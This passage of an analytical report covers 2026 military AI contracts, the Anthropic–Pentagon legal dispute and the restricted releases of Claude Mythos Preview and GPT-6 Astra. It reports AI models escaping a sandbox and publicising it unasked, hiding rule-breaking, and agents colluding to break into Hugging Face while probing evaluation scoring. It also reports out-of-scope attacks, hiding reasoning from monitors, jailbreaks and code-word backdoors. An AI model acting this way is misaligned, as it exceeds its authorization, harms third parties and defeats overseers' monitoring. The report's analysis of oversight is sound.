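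On the same day, Warren (2026) wrote to the heads of the seven companies other than OpenAI, which had received a separate letter from her in March. She asked how much of the military's queries and the models' outputs their cleared employees could see. She also asked whether a company's safety researchers had to be involved before the military used its model or could be informed afterwards, and whether the company could stop a use it considered unacceptable. A developer's answers would show how much of its ordinary monitoring still worked on a secret network.

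Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for replies by 20 July, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). Neither the Department of Defense nor the companies appear to have answered publicly.

### OpenAI's justification

Two days after Warren's letters, OpenAI published its principles for national security work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company said its agreement with the Pentagon excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that the democratic process should settle many of the hardest questions about military AI, and that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

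In its longer statement of principles, OpenAI accepts that powerful AI could help a government concentrate power, but it also expects authoritarian states to get the technology. If democracies went without it, the balance of power could shift against them. OpenAI therefore supplies democratic governments, refuses certain uses and offers to help courts, auditors and lawmakers understand the systems they oversee.

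The statement allows more than the short list suggests. OpenAI does not rule out helping to choose targets, although such systems would get "heightened scrutiny". The statement also does not require a person to approve every action a weapon takes. People can exercise "appropriate human judgment" by deciding in advance what kind of target a system may attack, where, and for how long. Under that definition, a weapon could select and strike a target by itself within limits a commander had set.

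In February, OpenAI had described further protections for classified systems in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and have security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow. The restriction makes it harder to build a drone that runs on ChatGPT, but a model in the cloud could still recommend targets to people or other software.

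Lawyers have criticized the wording of that contract, which forbids the military to use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where none of them does, the clause adds no limit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which Warren quotes, concluded that the language on autonomous weapons did not constrain the Pentagon at all. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change could not loosen the restrictions. The clause still does not restrict uses that those laws and policies already allowed. In March, OpenAI and the department added a clearer ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI said that the NSA and other military intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services.

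OpenAI's argument about democracy is strong because elected governments have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how an army fights. But the argument holds only if overseers can see what is happening. Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was still asking for the text of the contracts. OpenAI says that in August it offered tools to official oversight bodies and promised that they would keep control of their evidence and findings. Such tools could help reviewers who already have access to the records.

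Voters and lawmakers also can't settle by debate how often a model makes mistakes. OpenAI's principles require AI to be "reliable enough for the purpose" but don't name a test, a maximum error rate or a duty to publish results. The company plans to build up precedents as it judges individual projects and to share them with its staff. Outsiders would learn of any resulting changes to the principles, but not necessarily of the cases behind them.

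### The case for military testing

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, raised objections before GenAI.mil opened. She was commenting on the four 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for the news site DefenseScoop, and the institute republished her comments. She judged from public information and the latest evaluation results that the companies' models would probably fall short of the standards the military normally sets for systems that support critical work. She also argued that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for the military.

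She objected mainly to the process, saying that military testing and risk assessment usually take far longer than the Pentagon had allowed and that the department had recently cut its operational testing office in half. She considers independent checks of the maker's claims a basic requirement for military and safety-critical systems. A developer's system card cannot meet that requirement by itself, and neither can an independent security assessment like the Air Force's, because its assessors examined different claims.

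Khlaaf did not state her thresholds or compare them with particular scores, so readers cannot check her prediction. The models have also improved since 2025. She accepted that some experiments and research projects might not need such testing, and drafting a travel form is not critical military work. Her argument applies much better to the classified networks, where the department wants AI to support decisions in operations.

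The Pentagon does not seem to have answered her directly. The closest thing to a reply came from the unnamed official, who cited "wartime speed" and the need for several suppliers to Vincent. Neither reason shows that the models would pass military tests. A better defense is that officials want to keep GenAI.mil out of combat, which lowers the standard its models have to meet, but this does not cover the models going onto IL6 and IL7 networks.

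The Pentagon also had few people to work on the problem. Its responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan. A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI during that gap.

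Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization of the office. In October, GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing needs and give the council a formal charter, because the meetings could lapse again without one.

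## Claude and the Pentagon: a dispute over the developer's limits on use

Anthropic was not part of the classified-network agreements of May 2026, although the Pentagon had been using a government version of Anthropic's model, Claude, for more than a year. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to national security.

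### Claude Gov and its usage policy

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its models for government use, on 6 June 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies were already running the models in classified environments. Anthropic had changed the models in response to feedback from those customers. The models refused less often when given classified information, understood intelligence and defense documents better, and were stronger in cybersecurity and in languages important to national security.

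Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but its announcement named no tests and included no results. Results would have been most useful for judging the change to refusals. Training a model to stop refusing to work with classified reports about a nerve agent might also make it more willing to explain how to produce one. Anthropic could have reported refusal rates for both kinds of request, before and after the change, to show whether this had happened.

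More details came out in 2026, when Anthropic sued the government. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three protections on the public Claude: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov had a much weaker version of the safeguards. Software gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

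A usage policy is a set of rules that customers accept along with the model. Anthropic's policy rules out certain uses "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", so the company in effect releases the model for some purposes and withholds it for others. Its policy for the military was looser than the public one. By January 2026 the military policy allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could by itself pick a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch the strike.

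These two limits were set in a written policy that, Lin found, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also could not directly see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, authorized Claude at IL4 and IL5, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

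### From contract talks to a ban

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

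Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. An Anthropic executive who was there gave an account that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

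Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two different laws on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here". Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that one of the determinations did not reach the company until 19 March, ten days after the company had gone to court.

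### Each side's reasons

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that Anthropic based its proposed limits on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

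Amodei's case against mass surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But he also thought AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic added that dropping the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose.

If Claude became accurate enough, the reliability objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply. The main objection to surveillance would grow stronger, however, because a more accurate Claude would be better at tracking millions of people.

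The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei accepted that the military makes those decisions, but wanted exceptions concerning "high-level usage areas", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

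The Pentagon also had a practical worry that Claude might fail during an operation because of something its developer had done. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a fight. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told a hearing that the company might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

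Michael gave two examples of the company getting too close to operations. He said that Anthropic's leaders proposed at a December meeting that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive later questioned Claude's use in an operation when speaking to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company did to stop it.

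A commander would have good reason to reject a tool that might require calling its developer in California during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal.

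That is a good argument for buying from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, but it is a weaker argument for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur. The argument about lawful use also doesn't settle whether the model is reliable enough, because a use can be legal and still be beyond what the model can do.

### Evidence that Claude was not ready

According to Lin, Amodei based his reliability claim on Claude's training and testing. But her account of his emails includes no error rates, test names or descriptions of conditions in which Claude failed. Anthropic's system cards do not provide these details either. For example, none of the seven main parts of the Mythos 5.1 card is about choosing military targets.

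An invented example shows what such evidence might look like and why the required standard is so high. Suppose a system watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are legitimate targets and the rest are civilian, and it classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would flag 99 of the targets, but also 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, so half the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. An analyst who checked each one could catch many of the mistakes before anyone fired, but a fully autonomous weapon would have no such check.

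Anthropic's claim may well be right. The company knows its models better than anyone, and Claude has in rare cases worked around permission checks, which would be alarming in a weapon. But those cases come mostly from software work and don't show how often Claude would misidentify a truck.

Before the Pentagon approved a new Claude model for operations, the department and outside cloud companies tested it on prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic answered questions but did not run or supervise the tests. This account comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business. The government did not rebut the declaration and relied on part of it in its own argument.

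Ramasamy's description of the tests is more detailed than anything the Pentagon published when it launched Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, but Lin does not report any scores or say whether the tests covered autonomous weapons. The government disputed who should decide on the two forbidden uses, and does not seem to have argued that Claude was reliable enough for them.

### Two laws and two rulings

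Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because different courts review the two designations. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

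The final rulings reached opposite results. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for those actions | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
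| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Fair process | Notice had to come before the designation | Prompt notice and a chance to contest it were enough |

Differences in the wording of the laws explain part of the split. Lin held that Congress had aimed § 3252 at covert sabotage, not open disagreements over contract terms. She also faulted the Pentagon's decision process. Its own rules require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract, and the record contained no discussion of less drastic measures. In his memo, Michael linked the rising risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press",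 which helped persuade Lin that the government was punishing the company for speaking out.

The Pentagon's testing, rather than Anthropic's, mattered to Lin's decision. Ramasamy had explained that a deployed Claude model cannot change by itself and that Anthropic has no way to access it. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim that the company could interfere mid-operation and argued instead that it might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden fault.

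She was entitled to rule on the evidence in front of her, but testing offers less protection than her reasoning might suggest. A model trained to misbehave only when it sees a particular code word could pass thousands of ordinary tests, so Michael's worry about hidden behaviour was reasonable. The same worry applies equally to Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

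The appeals court focused on what Anthropic could do before delivery. Katsas wrote that the company builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he added that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

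This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. The two judges seem to have been considering different stages. Anthropic cannot control a model after deployment, but it could train the next one to refuse a forbidden task. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the appeals court upheld the designation even though the government had dropped its claim about control after deployment.

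Lin describes a case from 2025 in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the public model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. This refusal is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave, because Anthropic had adapted that version to refuse less. Katsas referred to more than one occasion, so there may have been other refusals.

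Neither ruling depended on whether Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon. At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He saw this as support for the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company. Amodei would probably have agreed that Claude was unpredictable, but he took that as a reason to keep it away from certain tasks.

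The majority's reading of the law could affect other developers. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that training restrictions into a model counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. Developers cite trained refusals in their system cards as evidence that a model is safe to release. Under this ruling, a defense secretary could cite some of the same refusals as a reason to exclude the model. The secretary would still have to determine that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

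Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that contractors would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. In her view, Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, which she distinguished from an American company openly building safety limits into its product.

### The rehearing request

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

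Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by the start of December, so one designation of Anthropic was still in force, while the other had been struck down. Defense contractors should treat the remaining designation as an active requirement, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

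### Moving work off Claude

Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its site for trying out AI tools, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. Lin's rulings later meant that the order no longer bound most of these agencies, but they did not require any agency to resume using Claude.

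On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen on 1 September. The order also covered contractors' work for the department.

It is unclear how much classified work has moved. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But government lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and in late August Lin referred to a version of its tools "currently in use".

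If the Pentagon replaced Claude, testers would need to repeat their tests on each new model, because the results for Claude cannot show how often Grok or Gemini would make a mistake in the same job. The new supplier may also impose fewer limits, or limits tied to existing law, as in OpenAI's contract. The Pentagon, whose responsible AI division was short of staff, would then have to decide for itself which lawful uses the model is too unreliable for.

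## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: restricted release of models with strong hacking ability

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic was deciding who should get its newest model. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, but did not put it on general sale. That summer, OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public but held back its most dangerous functions.

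### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic gave its reasons in the model's system card, the first it had published for a model it was not making generally available. Some standard hacking tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set, in each of ten attempts. In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in real open-source software and must find it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

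The gap was wider on Firefox. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of crashes from an old version of the browser, whose flaws Mozilla had since fixed, and asked it to turn them into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two bugs, but it still beat the older models when Anthropic removed them. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a successful attack did not amount to breaking into an ordinary user's computer.

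Mythos Preview's work on current software probably mattered more. With little human direction, it found zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and it often produced working demonstrations of how to exploit them. Anthropic reasoned that the same skill could help attackers or defenders, and decided to give defenders a head start. This is the strongest evidence in the card and the hardest for outsiders to check, because nobody can safely publish the details of a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it.

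External testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Anthropic notes in the card that its safety framework did not require the restriction. Under the framework, the company assessed the risks from known weapons, novel weapons, misalignment and automated research, but not hacking, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its leaders chose to restrict the model using their own judgement.

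### Who got access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software infrastructure and limited them to using it for cybersecurity work. The partners included Amazon Web Services, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also let outside groups, including "government organizations", test the model for hacking ability, loss of control, weapons and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's summary of that testing does not name the government bodies, but UK AISI published its own results.

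Filters monitored the partners' activity but blocked nothing, because Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to have the model's full abilities. Vetting the partners was therefore the main protection against misuse, but Just Security, a site on national security law, reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Monitoring might have caught misuse by such a group, but the filters would not have blocked its requests.

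Vetting customers also does nothing about a developer's own use of a model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. This was the first time the company had held such a review before a model's wide internal use. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and notify a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its success on several obscure public websites without being asked. In a few other cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear cases of this concealment in the final version. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely.

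### UK AISI's simulated attacks

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* centres on a practice network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Testers put the model inside the network, told it to attack, and gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

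Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

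The model did not complete a second practice network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, points out that UK AISI had been running the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier models. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. It could not say how the model would perform against well-defended networks, because its practice networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms did not count against the model.

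In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by three or more successes in about 18% of such comparisons, so the result on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence. Both versions had the same name, so a buyer could easily confuse their results.

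### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

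The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. The Commerce Department imposed the rule in a private letter, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the cause as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the demonstration task to eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all eight could do it. If so, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial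 interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

Officials had also seen evidence in Fable 5's favour before the launch. The US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a model.

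The order was also an odd match for the problem because it restricted only foreigners, while a weakness in the filters is just as useful to an American criminal. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

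To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, it gives some support to Anthropic's complaint that the suspension was unnecessary. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

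Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not explain what had been dangerous about the original version.

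OpenAI had a similar but milder experience that month, when it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered a preview to partners approved by the administration. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA.

### The attack on Hugging Face

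OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Astra did not take part, but Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked.

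No customer had asked for this, so stricter rules about customers would not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company later tested its safeguards against the incident and concluded that those in its public products would have stopped the attack. If that is right, OpenAI had protected its own research environment less well than the products it sold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused any research runs on frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then resumed them case by case under tighter isolation. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

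Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training or test run that used tools. It then required monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alarms, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and should otherwise pause the work. A runaway agent might therefore keep going for about an hour. That is far better than three days, but hundreds of agents working together could still do a lot of damage in that time.

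### Astra's path to release

OpenAI had not finished these changes when a second problem arose with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that OpenAI could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

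This doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extend monitoring to all use of the model with tools, and promise to have government agencies and safety organizations test it. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the model would have stayed under weaker security while staff were still finding out how dangerous it was.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them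 into working attacks. The threshold's definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI's examples cover only a few, so the company seems to have treated the threshold as met out of caution.

OpenAI's framework allowed it to release Astra despite the Critical label, provided it protected against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful, unauthorized actions. The company then had to judge whether it had reduced the risk enough, and it decided that it had.

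To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added filters, and made the model more cautious with accounts considered risky. In a jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not be enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past the filters.

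To test whether Astra would repeat what happened at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave it the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it had just studied closely, so the test reveals less about other kinds of failure.

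In the released product, a further set of classifiers reads Astra's reasoning and stops actions that look unauthorized. However, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that a model can behave better in tests while its written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes Astra itself as capable of hiding its reasoning from monitors. The classifiers also check Astra's actions, which provides some protection if its written reasoning is misleading.

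OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organizations in its Daybreak Access program got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The hacking functions had a separate, slower release schedule.

| Model | What the public could use | What selected users could use |
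|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Nothing | The full model, monitored but not blocked, for cybersecurity work only |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fable 5, with filters that pass blocked requests to an older model | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Most functions, including defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws | Advanced hacking functions, first for a small group of testers and later through a program called Daybreak Blue |

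Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the public version's safeguards may pause or stop tasks that have nothing to do with security, especially long ones done by agents. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's API stops. A government office that builds Astra into its own systems would need a plan for handling these interruptions.

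After Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) also added an appendix to the model's system card on 29 September. It covers "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra.

### UK AISI's result, 25 days later

On 28 September, UK AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of Astra. It ran the tests in simulation, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

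This is the reverse of OpenAI's result, in which Sol often attacked things it shouldn't have and Astra never did. Both results could be accurate, since the two organizations used different scenarios and may have tested different versions of Astra. UK AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so Astra may have scored higher partly because it was more skilled, while Sol tried and failed. Neither test estimates what happens in ordinary use, where the filters are on.

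The British result still weakens OpenAI's claim that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorized scope. The claim seems to hold for the situations OpenAI tested, but not for at least one situation it didn't test. Customers who decided in early September had only OpenAI's account. OpenAI may have known about the British findings before the release, since UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, but the publication date doesn't show whether it did.

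### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. It dropped that plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026).

The main concern with the first Astra was what the model could do, and OpenAI could respond by controlling who used which functions. That approach works poorly for a model that exceeds its instructions. If a hospital's trustworthy security team asks such a model to check the hospital's network and the model moves on to a supplier's network, vetting the team has not prevented the intrusion. Filters and monitoring can catch some of these actions, but OpenAI had written in *Path to Astra* that these safeguards "cannot replace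 good alignment" and that it wanted future models to behave well enough never to trigger them.

The decision is also evidence that OpenAI will stop a release because of alignment results, at least when the failure is clear and the previous model is already on sale.

### What restricted access gains and costs

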